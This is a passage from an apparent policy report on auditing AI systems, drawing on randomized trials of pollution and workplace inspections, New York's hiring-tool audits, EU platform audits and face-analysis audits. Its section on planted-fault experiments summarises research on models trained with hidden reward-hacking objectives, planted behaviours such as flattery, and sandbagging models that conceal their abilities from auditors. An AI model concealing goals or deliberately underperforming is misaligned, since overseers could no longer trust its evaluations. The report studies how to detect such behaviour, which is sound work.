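Frontier developers support outside tests but want to control how deep they go. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, holds that such tests complement internal ones rather than replace them. It says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should protect their training data and weights. It adds that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

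Brundage and colleagues would instead set access according to the risk and the confidence that readers need, and then find a secure way to provide it. Both sides accept that auditors need different access for different jobs, so they disagree largely about who decides what is necessary. The Forum describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors, while Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disagreements quickly. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the phrase.

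The developers' security argument is strong against giving auditors copies of the weights or permission to change a model, because a stolen frontier model could do far more harm than one incomplete audit. The argument is weaker against sharing safety cases, incident records and internal test results, which an auditor can read in a locked room. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

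In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. That may be true of source code, but the argument does not extend to weights or training records.

The Forum's own account of replication supports giving auditors deeper access. It reports that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find errors in the original work or surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. To rerun the tests, they may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact test procedures, which is much more than the public gets.

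### Auditors inside the company

One way to avoid the security problem is to use auditors who already work for the developer. An internal audit function is a team that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers should consider one too.

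Internal auditors can in principle see everything, throughout the year, without confidential information leaving the company. They can examine models that only staff use, which outside tests mostly miss, and they can follow a problem across departments. At a frontier developer, they might check whether a dangerous-capability test was sound, whether the monitoring system would have raised an alarm, and whether the right person approved the release.

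The obvious weakness of internal auditing is its limited independence. Outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially, and engineers who become auditors may end up checking controls they designed. A cooling-off period helps with the second problem. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model for the first, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists and decides who sees the most sensitive material. The evaluation group METR worked partly in this way when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report, relying mostly on the company's answers to detailed questions.

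Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, which may also be too infrequent for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases out of date before the next audit. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews of governance, automatic monitoring of systems and extra reviews after serious incidents.

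The argument for internal audit draws on professional standards and practice in other industries, not on tests of whether internal audit makes AI developers safer. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but it left known software flaws unpatched and hackers exploited them. An audit team that reads policies without checking the systems could easily miss a failure like that.

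Internal audits are of little use to an insurer or regulator who never sees the findings. An outside auditor could read the internal team's reports and repeat a random sample of the checks. If five of 50 reports were wrong, rechecking ten at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one of the wrong ones, at about a fifth of the cost of rechecking all 50.

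## Controlled experiments on audits and inspections

An auditor with good logs and deep access can learn a lot about an AI system without reducing the harm it does. Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones does not show whether audits help, because careful companies are more likely to seek audits. Suppose retailers whose AI agents get 0.5% of refund decisions wrong volunteer for audits, while retailers with a 1% error rate do not. The audited agents would have half the error rate even if the audits had changed nothing.

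Government inspections can instead look less effective than they are. Many inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) follow an accident or complaint, so the inspected workplaces may be more dangerous to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment. Assigning audits by lottery solves this problem. The audited and unaudited groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a large enough difference afterwards is probably an effect of the audit.

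### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat trial

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports the readings.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois. The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

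Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
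- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter (dust and soot), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% were within it in the repeat readings. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

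The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Accreditation alone may not fix AI auditing, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified and many of them still filed false readings.

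#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28%.

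This average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that the extreme readings were real. Most of the drop in pollution was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

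Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the most severe penalties for a bad result. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report falsely if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would have less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Their argument is plausible, and an insurer that copied only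 the central payment could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, under strong assumptions about the damage that pollution does. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. J-PAL describes how the state's software now picks the auditors but gives no results for the statewide scheme. Those results would be valuable because the two-year experiment may have been too short for auditors and the people who check them to start colluding.

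### When more inspections help

The same four economists ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, on the government's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants became only slightly more compliant.

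The extra inspections probably had a weak effect because the inspectors went to the wrong plants. They found fewer extreme polluters than the board's inspectors did at plants the board chose. The board usually inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it could inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the trial to build a model of the board's choices. In that model, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. This figure is simulated and depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the trial measured the weak effect of the extra inspections directly.

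The 2018 trial limits what regulators can conclude from the 2013 one, because it showed that more inspections alone are not enough. The audit reform gave the board more accurate information about which plants were worst, and even the board's own targeting of plants relied on poor information about pollution.

#### Workplace safety in the United States

California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (roughly 8% to 40%).

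The researchers also found no sign that inspections reduced businesses' employment, sales, credit ratings or chances of survival. This is some evidence against the claim that inspections make workplaces safer by driving employers out of business, though it does not rule out a small effect.

This study is not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the inspected workplaces, so they could not identify those that had been eligible but not selected. Instead, they matched each inspected workplace with another in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on their list. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the Department of Labor's review of the study of the same title, therefore rates its causal evidence as "moderate". It notes in the study's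 favour that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

A much larger federal study used a true lottery. It followed 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that OSHA had entered in inspection lotteries between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, workplaces that OSHA picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and the estimated reduction for those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

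*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the later published analysis of the same program, estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the difference probably arises because, within the next three years, OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery, and the smaller estimate does not adjust for this. The smaller estimate is still the more cautious one to use, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

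Even the smaller effect may be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented if the smaller estimate is right, or $1,400 if the larger one is. These figures exclude what employers spent on repairs.

Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the most benefit. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. Together with the second Gujarat trial, this suggests that an AI regulator with few staff should use complaints and incident reports to choose its targets. It should still choose some at random, because the researchers relied on OSHA's lottery to learn where inspections worked.

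Random sampling still makes sense inside an audit, where an auditor might draw 299 refund decisions at random to get an unbiased error rate for one retailer. A regulator choosing which of 1,000 retailers to visit is trying to prevent as much harm as possible, so it should use whatever it already knows.

### Hunting for planted faults in AI models

In most experiments on AI audits, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can score the auditors, which is rarely possible in a real audit. These experiments can't test whether a company would fix the faults that auditors find.

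#### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the best-known experiment of this kind. They first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training and so shape how it behaves. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of those flaws. It developed a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even in ways that training had never rewarded, and it did not readily reveal this objective.

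Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, a method that sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

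This result fits the argument that auditors need more than black-box access, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the black-box team one time in four. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which matters more. The training data was also unusually informative because it included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, and there may be no such documents when a fault arises by accident.

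In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's models would probably do better. The gain from pooling suggests that one failed investigation, at least by an AI agent, is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

#### Later experiments

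AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in early 2026, turned the game into a standard test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a particular country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behavior. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers compare the agent's success rate with each set.

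The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several tools that gave useful results on their own did not help the agent much when it had to decide how to use them and what the results meant. The behavior the researchers had planted was easier to detect in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from example conversations, which supports the suspicion that the original game was fairly easy.

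AuditBench shows that an insurer should not assume an audit was better just because the auditor had the model's weights. It does not overturn the case for white-box access, because it tested one kind of AI investigator, and a human specialist might use the same tools better.

A third experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute and published by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in December 2025, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Black-box tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example restored their hidden abilities, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model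 had been sandbagging.

How much deeper access helps therefore seems to depend on the fault. A tester can often provoke a habit like flattery by asking enough varied questions. If a model is hiding an ability, its answers don't reveal it, and the auditor may need permission to retrain the model. The sandbagging experiment also included models that were not hiding abilities, which let the researchers see false alarms. A retailer could lose its insurance cover over a false alarm.

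#### Early tests of an assurance method

The planted-fault experiments cover only the model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for examining a whole system and the people responsible for it. The method consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each of those people, a scoring guide based on good practice, and a template for the final report.

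The team tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to a system. They learned that assessors need room to adapt the method and that the timing of an assessment matters.

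These are useful trials of a draft, but they are weak evidence that the method works. Its designers carried out both assessments, and no second team examined the same systems with a different method. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using a method and getting the desired result. Two assessments with no comparison cannot establish such a link, and the researchers say larger and longer studies are needed. A simple next step would be to give two groups of assessors the same system with known faults, let only one group use the method, and count the faults each group finds.

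### Which design features have evidence behind them

In their 2022 review of audits in other fields, Raji and colleagues conclude that five things will be critical for AI audits: a good way of choosing whom to audit, independence in how auditors are selected and paid, access, clear standards, and publication of the results. Experiments support some of these much better than others.

| Feature | Evidence from experiments | What remains unknown |
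|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit | Randomly assigned extra inspections did little in Gujarat; better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many workplace injuries | How to predict which AI companies will cause harm, with so few records of past harm |
| Selecting and paying auditors | Random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and bonuses together cut false reports by about 80% | How much each part contributed, and whether any of them works in AI |
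| Access | Teams with weights and training data beat a black-box team, but an AI investigator did best with black-box tools | Whether deeper access leads companies to fix more faults |
| Standards | None of these experiments compared one standard with another | Whether a stricter or clearer standard makes AI systems safer |
| Publication | Public star ratings for factories in Maharashtra, another Indian state, made legal action by the regulator more likely in a pilot | Whether the ratings reduced pollution |

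The argument for clear standards relies on comparisons and examples. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programs they surveyed had specific rules about what to check. They warn that audits of companies' social and environmental conduct, by contrast, cover so much that a certificate can mean very little.

They also describe how a capable auditor can miss a serious fault because nobody told it to look. For years the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition products without comparing error rates between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, misidentification rates for Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times the rate for white men. NIST did not work for the companies it tested, so independence alone would not have prevented the omission.

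Every audit system in the survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often lack. The survey gives good reason to think auditors need this access, but it does not show how much is enough.

Another trial in Gujarat shows why information alone may not change much. According to J-PAL, the factories in the trial, in Surat, already had devices sending live emissions readings to the regulator. A lottery put half of them into a market where they had to hold permits for their pollution, and those factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had the same kind of monitoring, so the difference must have come from the market. An insurer that receives live data from a refund agent should therefore not expect fewer errors unless the data also affect the retailer's premium or cover.

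### How far the results carry over to AI

No published randomised study appears to have tested whether auditing AI systems makes them safer for the people who use them or are affected by them. The field experiments measured real harm, but in factories and workplaces, while the AI experiments measured whether auditors could find a fault in settings where the result did not affect anyone's safety.

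The lesson about who pays auditors probably carries over best to AI, since it depends on the relationship between auditor and client more than on the technology, but the size of the effect may differ. In Gujarat, auditors faked readings that they knew how to take. An honest AI auditor may miss a fault because the methods are poor, which changing who pays would not fix. Reputation may also matter more in AI, where there are fewer auditors and their work is more public. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but cite recent American financial history as evidence that oversight is still needed. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of frontier developers.

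Repeat checks carry over well to some AI audits. A pollution reading can be repeated because there is an agreed limit and a standard instrument. Similarly, a second auditor can compare an AI system's refund decisions with a written policy, and can check exactly the same cases as the first if the log is complete. There is no such test for the claim that a model will not deceive its developer, and two careful auditors could honestly disagree about it.

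An insurer could try most of the Gujarat system on refund agents. It could collect the audit fees in a common fund, assign auditors at random and pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the audits. If each audit costs $10,000, the repeats would add an average of $2,000 per retailer, for a total of $12,000. The safer retailer from the earlier example would pay up to $20,000 above its expected loss, which would cover the audits as long as the insurer's own costs stayed below $8,000.

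Penalties are the part of these experiments that applies least to AI. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, and the plants that responded were those with the most reason to fear closure. The fines in Illinois are tiny for a large AI developer, so an honest audit there might change its behavior very little unless customers, insurers or courts also react.

#### A trial that could be run now

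A randomised trial of audits for business agents would be fairly easy to design. Suppose the company behind the refund platform has 400 retailers as clients and chooses 200 by lottery for an audit. A year later, reviewers who do not know which retailers were chosen check 1,000 random decisions from each of the 400 retailers. At $5 a decision, the checking would cost $2 million.

If error rates average 1% and typically differ between retailers by 0.8 percentage points, this trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors of roughly a quarter. It would probably miss a 9% fall like the one in California. Detecting a fall that small would take almost 2,900 retailers, or fewer if researchers also measured each retailer's error rate beforehand. Even a large insurer might have to join with others to run such a trial.

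There are too few frontier developers for an experiment that audits some companies at random and compares them with the rest. A developer could instead list 40 of its safeguards, have an outside auditor examine 20 chosen at random, and later have a separate team attack all 40. If the audited safeguards held up better than the others, that would be evidence that the audit had helped. It would not show that the audit had made a catastrophe less likely, because catastrophes are too rare to compare how often they happen with and without audits.

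## What happened where audits became compulsory or public

Studies of audit rules in force can show what companies do when they may decide whether a rule applies to them, choose their own auditor and publish the report where few people will look. Studies that assign audits by lottery cannot show this, but they can isolate the effect of an audit. Studies of rules in force usually lack a good comparison group. Most measure whether companies complied, few measure whether companies corrected faults, and hardly any measure whether fewer people came to harm.

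### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to enforce compulsory bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

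The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and of each combination of the two. (If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median.) The main figure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law also does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

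The city left much of the audit method open. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

#### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check of what employers published. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The research team then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers. The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

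Employers that posted no audit report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision, so two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. An employer without a report might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere obscure. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

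The employers' replies fit this explanation. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether the human decisions that replaced them were fairer.

Some employers probably had audits they chose not to publish. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Employers have good reason to withhold an audit, since a poor impact ratio could help an applicant sue. A discrimination case can cost more than the highest fine, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

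This may be why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, about 2%, were below 0.8. Auditors said in the interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer had published an audit with ratios under 0.8 and then removed it before the study began.

#### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue). Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

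In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier 2%, which is a share of ratios, because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 of them would have a 37% chance of containing at least one. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so comparing only men and women would have revealed none of them.

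Missing data are a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45% of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the group it selects most often, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for Black applicants would be 30% (45 of 150), and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

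Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is unrealistic because it assumes that every missing applicant belongs to whichever group the researchers are looking at. When they assumed instead that missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even that result leaves far too much uncertainty for a regulator to clear the tools.

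Other faults made the audits hard to use:

- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or nothing about its own applicants.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, which can reveal nothing about the tool.
- More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out. Auditors evidently disagreed about which group to use for comparison.
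- Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

The requirement to repeat the audit every year seems to have had a limited effect. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Few reports identified the version of the tool, so even where there were two, a better ratio in the second could mean that the vendor had fixed the tool or only that different people had applied.

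Neither study measured discrimination in hiring. *Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

#### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints, but told the City Council that it had not received a significant number and was taking an "education-first approach". Applicants who never learn that software rejected them have little basis for a complaint.

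In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DCWP had not used its own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

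The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so DCWP's check could not have found employers that had published none. Failing to publish may be the more common way to break the law.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. DCWP cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring given how it had looked. The Comptroller holds that the law allows DCWP to search for violations on its own initiative, while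 *Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving it no such power.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm gains if employers fear stricter enforcement.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive cases at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises employers to list their hiring tools now. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so hiring tools will be only one of many demands on the new staff. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.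 If that study measures who gets hired, it could provide the evidence on harm that the audits do not.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes the list, so a company cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. At least once a year, each company must pay for an independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, which include removing illegal content, explaining its recommendation systems and assessing risks to society.

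The auditor has a right to access relevant data and premises and to get answers from staff. It must not have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year, its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report, with a response to each recommendation, within three months of receiving it. The platform can redact confidential parts of the public version, but the Commission gets the full report. Illinois gives its officials only a redacted copy of its AI audits.

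Accountancy firms did most of the first audits, whose reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Other auditors included FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and also audits hiring tools in New York. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, which may be less serious than it sounds. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with a minor fault in its complaint form could get the same overall result as one that had ignored its main risks. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, and those were often the duties the public cared about most.

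The main dispute is over what counts as passing. The Act requires platforms to act "diligently" and to take "reasonable" and "effective" measures, but there is no agreed test for those words. The platform gives the auditor its own benchmarks, and the auditor has to decide whether they are good enough. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford University, argued in 2024 that audits of this kind favour procedures that are easy to standardise and count over careful decisions about speech. The Illinois audit of AI developers is open to the same objection.

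The loose benchmarks also make it hard to compare one round of audits with the next. When the opinion on a duty changes from negative to positive, the platform may have fixed a fault, or the benchmark or auditor may have changed. The platforms' published responses are evidence that audits prompt promises to correct faults. But the platforms write these responses themselves, and a later auditor usually checks whether a procedure exists, not whether users are better off.

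The clearest changes came after the Commission acted. In August 2024 TikTok withdrew a programme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened a case and before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that case in 2023, before anyone had audited X under the Act.

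### Face-analysis products before and after a public audit

The best evidence that publishing audit results can correct faults in AI comes from two studies that no law required. In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They compared error rates by sex and skin colour, and all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies received the results before publication, and the study named them.

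Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ (Megvii) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
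| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

Within seven months of the first study, all three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors. It is unclear how much of this improvement the audit caused.

The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so even IBM's fall, the smallest of the three, is much too large to be due to chance.

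Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, so the products might have improved anyway. The design cannot rule this out, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. But the change was so large that a general trend is unlikely to explain all of it. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by as many percentage points as IBM's did, it would have started at 49%, about the same as random guessing. If it had fallen by as many as Face++'s did, it would have started at 62%, which is worse than random guessing. Amazon could have been improving more slowly, though, and a slower trend could account for part of the change at the three companies tested in 2017.

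The companies might also have tuned their products to the test, since they knew which photographs the researchers had used or could have assembled similar ones. For IBM, at least, tuning does not seem to explain much. The company reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own similar set of faces, while the researchers found 17% on theirs. A product tuned to the researchers' photographs should have done better on them. The gap is also a good reason not to accept a developer's own retest as proof that a problem is fixed.

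Finally, the named companies may have been more willing or able to fix the problem than the other two. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, which suggests the repair was well within its abilities. A public audit can only prompt repairs that a company knows how to make, and collecting more varied photographs is much easier than, say, stopping a model from deceiving its developer.

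The first audit probably did cause a large part of the improvement, though nobody can say how large. The improvement was in one fault on one test, and the studies did not measure harm. A product that recognises everyone equally well can still harm people if the police misuse it. Raji and colleagues credit outside audits of algorithms more generally with voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits and redesigned products. In June 2020, for example, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition and IBM left the general-purpose market. Both companies acted during protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the protests.

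### Inspecting the auditors: evidence from accounting

Neither New York nor the EU has a body whose main job is to check the auditors' work, as financial auditing in the United States does. Congress created that body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, re-examining a selection of their audits. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

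The most convincing studies use differences in when or where inspections began. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those whose auditors were in countries that refused. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of having manipulated their profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before the inspections began. Because foreign governments decided on access, careful auditors could not skew the comparison by volunteering for inspection.

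Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors the PCAOB began inspecting at different times. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected news in the companies' profits, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible.

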